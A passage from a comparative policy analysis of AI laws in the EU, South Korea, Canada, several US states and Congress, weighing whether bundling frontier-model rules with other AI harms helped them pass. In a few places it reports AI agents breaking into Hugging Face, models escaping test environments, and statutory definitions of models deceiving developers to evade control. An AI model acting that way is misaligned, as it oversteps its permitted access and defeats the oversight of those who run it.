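According to the regulation, the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards were not ready and governments had not set up national authorities. The record supports both explanations, but not the conclusion that the frontier provision pushed out the high-risk rules. Only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's guidelines on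 which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The model rules needed neither. A single office in Brussels enforces them, and developers can rely on a code of practice that was ready in 2025. Many companies also wanted the delay. Far more companies sell or use high-risk systems than train frontier models, so the high-risk rules had more opponents in more countries. Neither explanation for the delay depends on what the act requires of frontier developers.

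### Enforcement against model developers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since 2 August 2025, but nobody could penalize them until the Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, though few of them will still be among the most advanced by then.

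The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines. Developers of the most advanced models must address loss of human control, along with cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading information, even if its model is safe. This power matters especially for loss of control, since officials will seldom be able to prove that a model is dangerous without examining it.

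In July 2026, weeks before the year without penalties ended, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The office is also small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Crowding out could therefore happen in practice even though the law's text shows none. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's responsibilities beyond models. The office now supervises most AI systems that a model developer or its sister companies build on their own model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, it supervises a hiring tool that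 a frontier developer builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises a rival's tool built on the same model.

The wider role brings work with deadlines. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach by one of these systems, the office must say within four months whether it will act. The act sets no such deadline for evaluating a frontier model. If a platform's chatbot starts making fake nude images from photographs of schoolchildren, the office will face angry parents, a formal request from a national regulator and a four-month deadline. It will face none of these pressures if a model slowly gets better at evading its developer. Lord Stevenson worried that the British regulator Ofcom already had too much to do, and the same worry applies to the AI Office.

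The Omnibus requires that the office receive adequate resources and lets it recover enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. Whether one team's work limits another's will depend on the budget. Comparing how many staff evaluate models with how many handle complaints about chatbots and platforms would be a useful test in a year or two.

### Whether the wider act helped the EU's model rules

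The argument that bundling helped rests on the Council's voting rules. A proposal needs the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, and at least four states representing more than 35% can block it. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the population, so in November 2023 they would have needed only one more government to block a separate law on models. Blocking the larger bill would also have put at risk other provisions they wanted, such as the police exceptions France sought. All three had spent more than two years negotiating the rest of the act.

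Timing also favored using one bill. When ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous, the EU's AI bill was already halfway through the legislature, so Parliament could add duties to it within months. A new bill would have had to start with a Commission proposal, since Parliament cannot introduce one itself. A separate law proposed in 2024 would probably have reached the Council in 2025 or 2026, when the Commission was trying to simplify its rules. Britain, which in 2024 promised a law only for the most powerful models, still has no AI act.

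The model rules, however, show signs of haste. Negotiators settled on the 10²⁵ threshold in the last weeks of talks that were mostly about other things, and the Commission was reviewing it before anyone had paid a fine. Parliament's original risk duties covered every foundation model, but the final ones cover only the most capable. A separate law might have had its own hearings, technical advice on the threshold, and penalties to match the size of the harm. The larger act also carries a continuing risk, because any campaign to weaken the hiring rules reopens the text that contains the model rules. Legislators could have changed the model rules in 2026, but left them alone.

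The first argument is stronger, mainly because three large governments had publicly opposed binding rules. It still depends on a guess about how they would have voted on a different bill. They might have accepted a narrow law on models, which would have affected a few American companies more than their own.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law has the same three-part shape. Its full title names developing AI first and building trust second. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2024 after the ruling and opposition parties reached an agreement, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The law merged 19 bills. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that it took effect on 22 January 2026, making South Korea the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive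 AI law.

The order of the words in the title is informative. The act is partly an industrial policy, with support for research, data centers and companies, and it combines this with what the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* calls baseline obligations for trust, safety, transparency and user protection. Binding duties fall on three kinds of AI only, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*:

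- **High-impact AI**, used in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loans. Operators must explain the system's results, have a plan to protect users, let people intervene, and keep records.
- **Generative AI**, which produces text, images or sound. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses it, and label output that people could mistake for the real thing.
- **High-performance AI**, the Korean term for frontier models. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

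Operators of high-impact AI must only "make efforts" to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they put it into a product, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). By the criteria used to rank harms in the invented AI Protection Act, the South Korean law gives discrimination more than a mention but less than a binding duty.

The science ministry, not the Assembly, decided which models count as high-performance. In the decree that puts the act into practice, it set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore meets the EU's threshold for systemic risk but not South Korea's for high performance. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the ministry missed its June 2025 target for publishing a draft of the decree and released it in September. Companies then had about four months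 before the law took effect.

Leaving the threshold to a ministry makes it easier to pass a provision on frontier models. Members of the Assembly could agree that very large models need safety duties without agreeing on which companies those duties would cover, so their votes are poor evidence of support for any particular rule.

Enforcement is the weakest part of South Korea's act. Failing to label generative AI can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. That is also the maximum fine for any violation of the act. Companies can be fined directly for not telling users about AI or not appointing a local representative, but a developer that neglects the safety of a frontier model is fined only if it ignores a ministry order to fix the problem. For a developer that spends $100 million on training, the maximum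 fine is about 0.02% of that cost.

Yoo reports that the government has also promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least the first year. The pause on investigations matters more than the pause on fines. Anyone can see a mislabeled video, but outsiders usually cannot see when a developer has failed to assess whether its model can deceive its testers, so without investigations the ministry would have to rely on what the developer chooses to send.

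Officials called the safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to Jie. That holds only among individual countries, since developers in the EU had owed similar duties since August 2025. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the law in a wider shift toward risk-based rules, after the EU's act and Colorado's.

Bundling probably helped South Korea's frontier provision become law. The country had few developers near the threshold, so there was little domestic demand for a law about them and little domestic opposition. Because the provision was attached to industry funding and rules on deepfakes, it could pass without anyone needing to campaign for it. On its own, it might never have been anyone's top priority.

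The same history can also be read as evidence that using a single law weakened the safety duties. The law's first aim is to develop the industry, and its safety duties are enforced as mildly as the rest, with one low fine for everything, a long grace period, and orders before penalties. A fine that may embarrass a small company over an unlabeled advertisement is too small to matter to a frontier developer. A separate frontier law would have forced the Assembly to consider what penalty such companies would notice, but it might not have got past a first hearing.

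Both arguments can be right, since one is about whether the provision passed and the other is about what it contains. The Korean law is a better guide to the first. It is hard to guess how strict a separate law would have been, because the country's parties had agreed on promoting AI and a stricter law would have conflicted with that agreement.

### Canada's Bill C-27

Canada's government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. The bill contained three proposed laws, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*. The first would have replaced Canada's main privacy law for businesses, and the second would have created a tribunal to hear privacy cases. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems.

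Mondaq's *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* reports that the government surprised many people by putting AIDA in a privacy bill, and that it had consulted industry and civil society little beforehand. AIDA left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations. According to the AI Safety Gov Tracker, the government's examples were hiring systems, biometric identification, systems that influence behavior, and self-driving vehicles. Like the EU's first draft, AIDA initially focused on uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models.

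Members objected almost at once to combining AIDA with the privacy measures, and in November 2022 the Speaker of the House of Commons agreed to let them vote on the two separately at second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle. Both parts passed that stage in April 2023, and the whole bill went to the industry committee.

The separate votes are useful evidence because most bundles never let members support one part and reject another. A majority voted to let each part go forward on its own, so Canada did not obviously need the kind of package described in the earlier vote-trading examples to get either part through the Commons. But the Speaker's decision split only the vote, and the two parts still had to share one committee and one timetable.

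In November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out, the industry minister sent the committee amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose AI, but the committee never adopted them. On 30 November, members debated a motion to divide C-27 into a privacy bill and an AI bill (openparliament.ca, 2023). According to the site's machine-written summary, which carries a warning that it can contain errors, the governing Liberals accused the Conservatives of obstruction, while the Conservatives called the bill outdated and defended their tactics. Both sides could be right, since a party may want to delay a bill and also have a good case for splitting it.

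The bill stayed whole. The committee then began to go through it clause by clause, starting with the privacy measures. The AI Safety Gov Tracker gives the rest of the timetable:

- 29 May 2024: the committee pauses its clause-by-clause review.
- 26 September 2024: it meets once more on the bill.
- 21 November 2024: it confirms that the pause will last until at least February 2025.
- 6 January 2025: Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announces his resignation and Parliament is prorogued, which ends the session and kills every unfinished bill.

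Committees take clauses in order, and this one stopped before it reached the AI clauses. AIDA was at the back of the bill, so a dispute over privacy was enough to stop it, whatever members thought about AI. Of the three histories, this one shows most clearly how legislation was harmed, and the explanation doesn't depend on anyone's priorities.

Combining privacy and AI in one bill also hurt the privacy legislation. The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead as Parliament prorogued* (2025) quotes a critic, Hatfield, who said that "Canadians should have gotten privacy legislation" after waiting about a decade for it. If the House had divided the bill in November 2023, the committee might have finished a privacy law in the next thirteen months, since it would not also have had to hear witnesses on AI.

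Other facts make this less certain, because splitting the bill would have removed only one of several reasons for delay. Canada's previous attempt at privacy reform had no AI act attached, and it also failed, because the government called an election in 2021. The 2025 prorogation ended bills that had nothing to do with AI. The Liberals held a minority of seats, so they needed another party's help to move any bill through committee, and a privacy bill alone would have faced the same dispute over privacy.

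AIDA arguably got further inside the privacy bill than it would have alone. The government was already committed to privacy reform and had to find time for it. This helped a thinly prepared AI law pass second reading within a year of its introduction, and the minister could propose adding duties for general-purpose AI while it was in committee. Despite this advantage, AIDA did not become law, and the bundling also hurt its preparation. Because AIDA was added to an existing bill, the government did not have to consult people first, and much of the later trouble came from people it had not consulted.

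After the bill died, Canada was left with a patchwork of rules. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* points to federal Treasury Board instruments on the government's own use of AI, regulators in particular industries, and Ontario's Bill 194, which covers AI in that province's public sector. None of these puts duties on the developers of frontier models. The federal government that took office in 2025 appointed a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said that Canada would put less weight on regulation and more on the economic benefits.

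South Korea and Canada were both in political turmoil while their AI bills were pending. South Korea's National Assembly impeached the president on 14 December 2024 and passed the AI Basic Act twelve days later. Canada's Parliament closed eleven days after that, with C-27 still in committee. Under the theory of limited attention, a crisis of that size would be expected to sink an AI bill in either country, but the South Korean parties had already agreed on a text and needed only a vote, while the Canadian committee had months of work left on the privacy clauses alone. Both bills were bundles, so bundling alone cannot explain why one survived.

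## State laws in California, New York, Colorado and Texas

American states can be roughly compared with one another because their legislators faced the same technology and many of the same lobbyists at about the same time. The EU, South Korea and Canada each passed or lost a single bill, with no similar bill nearby to compare it to. California and New York wrote separate bills for separate harms. Colorado and Texas each began with one general law on AI systems that make important decisions about people.

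The states also differ in ways unrelated to bill design. Governor Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A frontier AI bill there therefore has unusually powerful local opponents.

### California's 2024 veto

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, dealt only with catastrophic risk. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or something equally grave. Developers would have had to take reasonable measures against such harm and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. They would also have needed a way to switch off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon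 Valley* (2024), but not copies that other people had downloaded.

California's Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute's *sb 1047 veto*. Governor Newsom vetoed the final bill on 29 September 2024. He had already signed 17 narrower AI bills that month, on subjects such as sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes, labels on AI-generated images and digital copies of performers.

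Newsom mainly objected to the threshold. He argued that a rule based on a model's size would miss small but dangerous models, while applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large ones. He wanted the law to consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, as Colorado's law and the EU's first draft did. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

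In the same message, Newsom pointed to the bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". This is the closest any state record comes to showing that attention to present harms displaced a frontier provision, since the signed bills let him reject SB 1047 without seeming to neglect AI. But he did not suggest that he would have signed SB 1047 if the other bills had failed, and industry had opposed it on its merits. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for stopping a bill it thought would have "stifled AI innovation".

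AB 2930, the most demanding present-harm bill of 2024, also failed. It addressed discrimination by automated decision systems, and the session ended without a final vote on it. The laws that passed mostly required little of any one company.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took no position on any particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The comparison below relies mainly on an analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

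| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Reasonable measures against critical harm | Publish a plan and follow it, with no set standard |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
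| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No duty |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Cloud providers | Must check customers who might train a covered model | No duty |
| Updating the threshold | A new state board | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
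| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The two bills also punish different things. SB 1047 would have penalized a developer whose model caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own plan, or for making a misleading statement. If a model helped someone kill 60 people, a developer that had published a plan, followed it and reported the attack on time would owe no penalty under SB 53, though victims could still sue under other laws. Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the same shift from liability to transparency in the frontier bills that New York and Michigan legislators wrote after the veto.

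Pressure from companies explains these changes better than Newsom's stated objection does. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold he had criticized and added a second test of size, the developer's revenue. It dropped the audit, the shutdown duty and the heavy penalties, none of which he had singled out in his message. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first offense involving a model that cost $200 million in computation would have been up to $20 million.

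More cuts came late in SB 53's passage. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's list of changes, made "to address opposition concerns", includes these:

- Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
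- They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers.
- They let developers keep risk assessments of models in internal use out of public reports, and send the state a confidential summary instead.
- They removed contractors, and so outside testers, from the whistleblower protections.

By contrast, one change broadened the definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier version set the threshold at harm to more than 100 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the final version lowered it to 50.

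The votes are almost no guide to how legislators ranked these harms. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, and a committee had approved an earlier version by 10 to 0. Members supported SB 1047 and SB 53 by similar margins although the bills would have had very different effects, so the negotiations over amendments and the governor's decision mattered far more than the votes.

### What counts as catastrophic in California

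SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

1. gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
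2. carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
3. evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 requires both harm of the specified size and one of the three behaviors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these elements as if any one were enough, which would make the law much broader than it is. The law excludes information that is already public in similar form, lawful federal activity, and losses in share value.

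This definition is much narrower than the EU's "systemic risk", which can include large-scale discrimination. If a chatbot encouraged 60 teenagers to harm themselves over a year, the total would pass the threshold of 50, but the harm would not come from a single incident and probably would not involve any of the three behaviors, so legislators who wanted to address it needed another bill.

The list of incidents that developers must report is narrower still. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so that clause would not have required a report. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. A company and the state could reasonably disagree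 about whether the July incident qualifies. Before the late amendments, some categories covered incidents that caused no actual harm.

SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million can face its civil penalty. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model above the threshold, hide an incident, and owe no fine under the act. Under the ranking criteria used for the invented AI Protection Act, such a company has a binding duty without a penalty.

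SB 53 contains one small bundle. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, with seats for universities and labor unions. The University of California and the state's labor federation both supported the bill, though they may have done so without the consortium. The CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature funds it, so it cost the state nothing at first.

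### The companion-chatbot and automated-decision bills

In its 2025 session, the California legislature also passed two chatbot bills alongside SB 53. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. They must also remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. People harmed by a violation can sue. Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, after its sponsors had dropped a ban on reward techniques that keep users coming back. He vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, the same day.

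AB 1018 was the successor to the failed 2024 bill on automated decisions. It would have let people challenge decisions made with the help of software about jobs, homes and loans. The Assembly passed it, but it stalled in the Senate in September 2025. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that had approved SB 53 and wrote the background paper comparing the two kinds of risk.

There is little sign that either bill affected SB 53. CalChamber and two technology trade groups wrote a joint letter asking for further changes to SB 53. The passages that the committee reproduced discuss thresholds, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, but not chatbots or automated decisions. SB 53's success also does not explain the failure of AB 1018, because a similar bill had failed the year before, when the governor vetoed that year's frontier AI bill.

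A better explanation for AB 1018 is that, like the EU's high-risk rules, it would have applied to far more organizations than a frontier law does, including employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals. SB 53 also required frontier developers to do things many of them already did. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill "would formalize practices" that the company and many competitors follow.

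The list of SB 53's supporters is further evidence against crowding out. It has more than 50 names, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, privacy groups, several unions and organizations focused on extinction. Groups that mainly campaign on present harms supported a bill that did nothing about those harms. The nine groups that opposed the bill or demanded amendments all represented business. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the September amendments.

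Displacement may also have occurred without appearing in these records. A senator who had already voted against the chamber of commerce on SB 53 and SB 243 may have been reluctant to do so a third time on AB 1018, and would not have written that reason down.

### California's laws in 2026

Over three weeks in September 2026, California acted on several AI harms. Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on the 9th and 13 bills to protect children from technology on the 10th. On the 18th he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On the 30th he signed bills on workers, health care, deepfakes and fraud.

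SB 947, the bill on automated decisions in the workplace, covers part of what AB 1018 would have done. It prohibits employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on software, a person must corroborate the result and the employer must notify the worker (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025. CalChamber opposed the 2026 bill because of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). But landlords, lenders and hospitals had reason to oppose it only as employers.

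Another of the bills requires gene synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It addresses the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic without putting any duty on AI developers. Separate bills made this easy, since gene synthesis companies and AI developers did not have to argue over the same text.

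California has two laws on who may carry out AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that they set criteria for independent verifiers and create a registry of auditors by January 2029. Other statutes determine who needs an audit. OpenAI supported both laws, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them as a California-only regime.

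Another law signed that month, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets an injured child or a parent sue. WilmerHale notes that it was the only bill in the group to create a new private right to sue. California requires audits of chatbots that talk to children, but not of frontier models that might help someone build a weapon. This priority matches the message tests, in which messages about children ranked above those about extinction.

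In November California published recommendations that would revive much of SB 1047, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, outside experts would test models during training and use, and officials could order a shutdown in an emergency. Unlike SB 1047, the recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

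California Governor Gavin Newsom's office justifies the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments, the kind of evidence Newsom asked for in 2024. The proposals still need legislation, and Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so another governor will decide whether to sign it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The act defined critical harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through large-scale weapons or crimes committed by AI, according to States Newsroom's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the act.

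New York governors, unlike Newsom in 2024, can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment, a few months later. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in early 2026.

| | As passed, June 2025 | After amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
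| Catastrophic harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50, or more than $1 billion, as in California |
| Release | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |

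Most of the changes copy SB 53, and Hochul presented the result as a shared benchmark for the two states. The changes also cut the fines by 90% and removed the ban on unsafe releases. But the original act was less strict than SB 53 in at least one way. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is harder to show than SB 53's foreseeable risk.

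Tokson and colleagues expect a first law to make later ones easier to strengthen. New York's experience partly supports this. California's SB 53 made it easier for Hochul to sign a frontier AI law, because she could point to a large state that already had one, but it also let companies insist on its milder terms. If California had enacted SB 1047, the same wish for matching rules might have pushed New York toward requiring audits and shutdown capabilities.

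New York addressed some other AI harms through its state budget, passed in May 2025. The budget included rules for companion chatbots and a requirement to tell shoppers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. Both were riders on a must-pass bill, of the kind Krutz studied in Congress. In December 2025, Governor Hochul also signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. A broad bill on discrimination by high-risk AI, similar to Colorado's act, did not become law that year.

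No change to the RAISE Act moved anything into or out of these other laws. The amendments responded to companies and to California, and the chatbot rules were already law before the RAISE Act passed.

### Frontier laws enacted in 2026

Illinois was the only state to enact a new frontier AI law in the first ten months of 2026. New York's legislation that year amended an existing act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with such laws. Connecticut and Virginia passed laws on independent AI verification, but the report does not count them as frontier states.

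Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that legislators modeled it on the California and New York bills, and that Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar. The act goes further than those bills by requiring major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

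Alarm about the Hugging Face incident cannot explain Illinois's audit requirement, because the legislature finished its regular session before July. The requirement also shows that SB 53 did not set a permanent limit on what states would demand. Massachusetts and Michigan have similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats as part of an emerging agreement on published safety plans. Congress may still override all of these laws.

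### Colorado's act on high-risk systems

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 in May 2024, four months before the SB 1047 veto. The act covered one harm, discrimination, in eight areas: education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. It had no provisions specific to frontier models. Developers of high-risk systems and the organizations that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those organizations also had to assess each system's impact, tell people when it helped make a decision about them, and offer an appeal. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $20,000.

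Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before its duties were due to begin in February 2026. They tried in the spring of 2025 and failed. In August 2025, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a state budget gap, and legislators resumed negotiations over the act. When the talks collapsed, the sponsors replaced their bill with one that only delayed the duties until 30 June 2026.

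In May 2026 Colorado's legislature repealed its AI act before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. It requires companies that use automated tools in important decisions to notify people, explain unfavorable results, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. These requirements are due to start in January 2027.

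For two years, Colorado law contained a binding duty on discrimination, backed by a penalty, but it was never enforced. There was no frontier provision to displace it. The budget competed for legislators' attention in August 2025, but they had also failed to agree three months earlier, when the budget was less pressing. As with AB 1018, the act's costs fell on many kinds of organization, and its opponents had several chances to reopen it before it took effect.

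Despite Colorado's troubles, a Washington legislator introduced a bill on high-risk AI for the 2026 session, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026).

### Texas's shrinking bill

Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, HB 1709, in December 2024. It resembled Colorado's act, with a duty of reasonable care for those who build, distribute or use high-risk systems, and regular impact assessments. It also banned practices such as manipulating people and scoring citizens on their behavior.

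In March 2025 Capriglione filed a much shorter replacement, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June. It dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies. It kept most of the bans, but many now depend on intent. The act bans developing or using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage suicide or crime, or violate constitutional rights. It also bans systems whose sole purpose is to make child sexual abuse images.

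Suppose a company's hiring software rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men because it learned from the company's past decisions. HB 1709 would have required the company to look for this bias and try to fix it. HB 149 requires proof of intent, so the difference in outcomes is not enough to show a violation, and companies almost never set out to build biased hiring software. HB 149 also requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to correct a problem before suing.

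Texas's act mentions more kinds of harm than any other law in this comparison but requires less of private companies. It let legislators act on discrimination, manipulation, child abuse images and government surveillance in one vote, which is the usual appeal of combining harms in a bill. But legislators dropped the duties that would have cost businesses most from the earlier version, HB 1709. That version had focused on uses of AI, as Colorado's act did, and neither Texas version regulated frontier models as such.

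In the same session as its general AI law, Texas passed separate laws on AI-generated child sexual material and on financial fraud using AI-generated media. Both punish people who misuse AI, and ordinary businesses had little reason to object to either.

### Separate and general laws compared

The three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, passed them as separate bills, while Colorado and Texas, which tried general laws, have no frontier law. This is only limited evidence for separate bills. Colorado and Texas never put a frontier provision in their general laws, so nobody knows whether one would have survived. Party control may also help explain why Texas has no frontier law, since Republicans control the state, while the other four have Democratic governors and legislatures. And the EU and South Korea passed frontier provisions inside general laws.

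The stronger pattern is that duties on thousands of ordinary employers, lenders and hospitals failed or shrank in California, Colorado and Texas, in separate and general bills alike, while frontier provisions passed once they imposed little burden on the few companies they covered. Separate bills did keep a dispute over one bill from blocking another. SB 53 became law while AB 1018 was stuck in the Senate, whereas Canada's AI act was held up by a dispute over privacy and died.

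| Bill | Harms covered | Fate | What was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Vetoed September 2024 | The whole bill |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Signed September 2025 | Audits, 90% of the maximum penalty, power to update the scope |
| California SB 243 | Unsafe companion chatbots | Signed October 2025 | Ban on reward techniques |
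| California AB 1018 | Discrimination and errors in automated decisions | Stalled in the Senate, September 2025 | SB 947 later covered firing and discipline only |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | Ban on unsafe releases, 90% of the maximum penalties |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Catastrophic risk | Signed July 2026 | Yearly audits stayed in |
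| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination | Signed May 2024, delayed, replaced May 2026 | Duty of care, impact assessments |
| Texas HB 1709, later HB 149 | Discrimination, manipulation, child abuse images, government surveillance | HB 149 signed June 2025 | Duty of care and impact assessments for private companies |

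## Bargaining in the US Congress over preemption, child safety and catastrophic risk

Congress can override almost any of the state laws on frontier models, chatbots and hiring software. Since 2025, this power, called preemption, has been the main bargaining chip in its negotiations on AI. Many companies want one national rule instead of fifty state rules, and members who want to impose duties on those companies can offer preemption in return. Hardly anyone proposed such a trade in 2024.

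### The 2024 road map

In May 2024 four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a bipartisan road map for AI legislation after months of briefings with executives, campaigners and experts. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* found that the road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risk only once, in a note that some people at one briefing were "quite concerned" that AI could cause severe harm, while others were more optimistic.

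That count slightly understates the road map's content, since the senators also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence and assess its dangers. But they left all the lawmaking to committees, and their most definite request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense. They wanted Congress to start through emergency appropriations, which *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a close reading of the text, describes as routine for spending that is not really an emergency.

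Some members had already proposed binding rules. In August 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley suggested that a federal agency license advanced models. IBM opposed licensing and wanted courts to hold companies liable for harm instead. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney did not expect a law that year because, he said, Congress moves slowly.

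None of these proposals offered companies protection from state law, and companies had little need for it at the time. No state had a frontier AI law, and California's SB 1047 had not yet reached the governor. Frontier developers had much more reason to want a federal law once states began to write their own.

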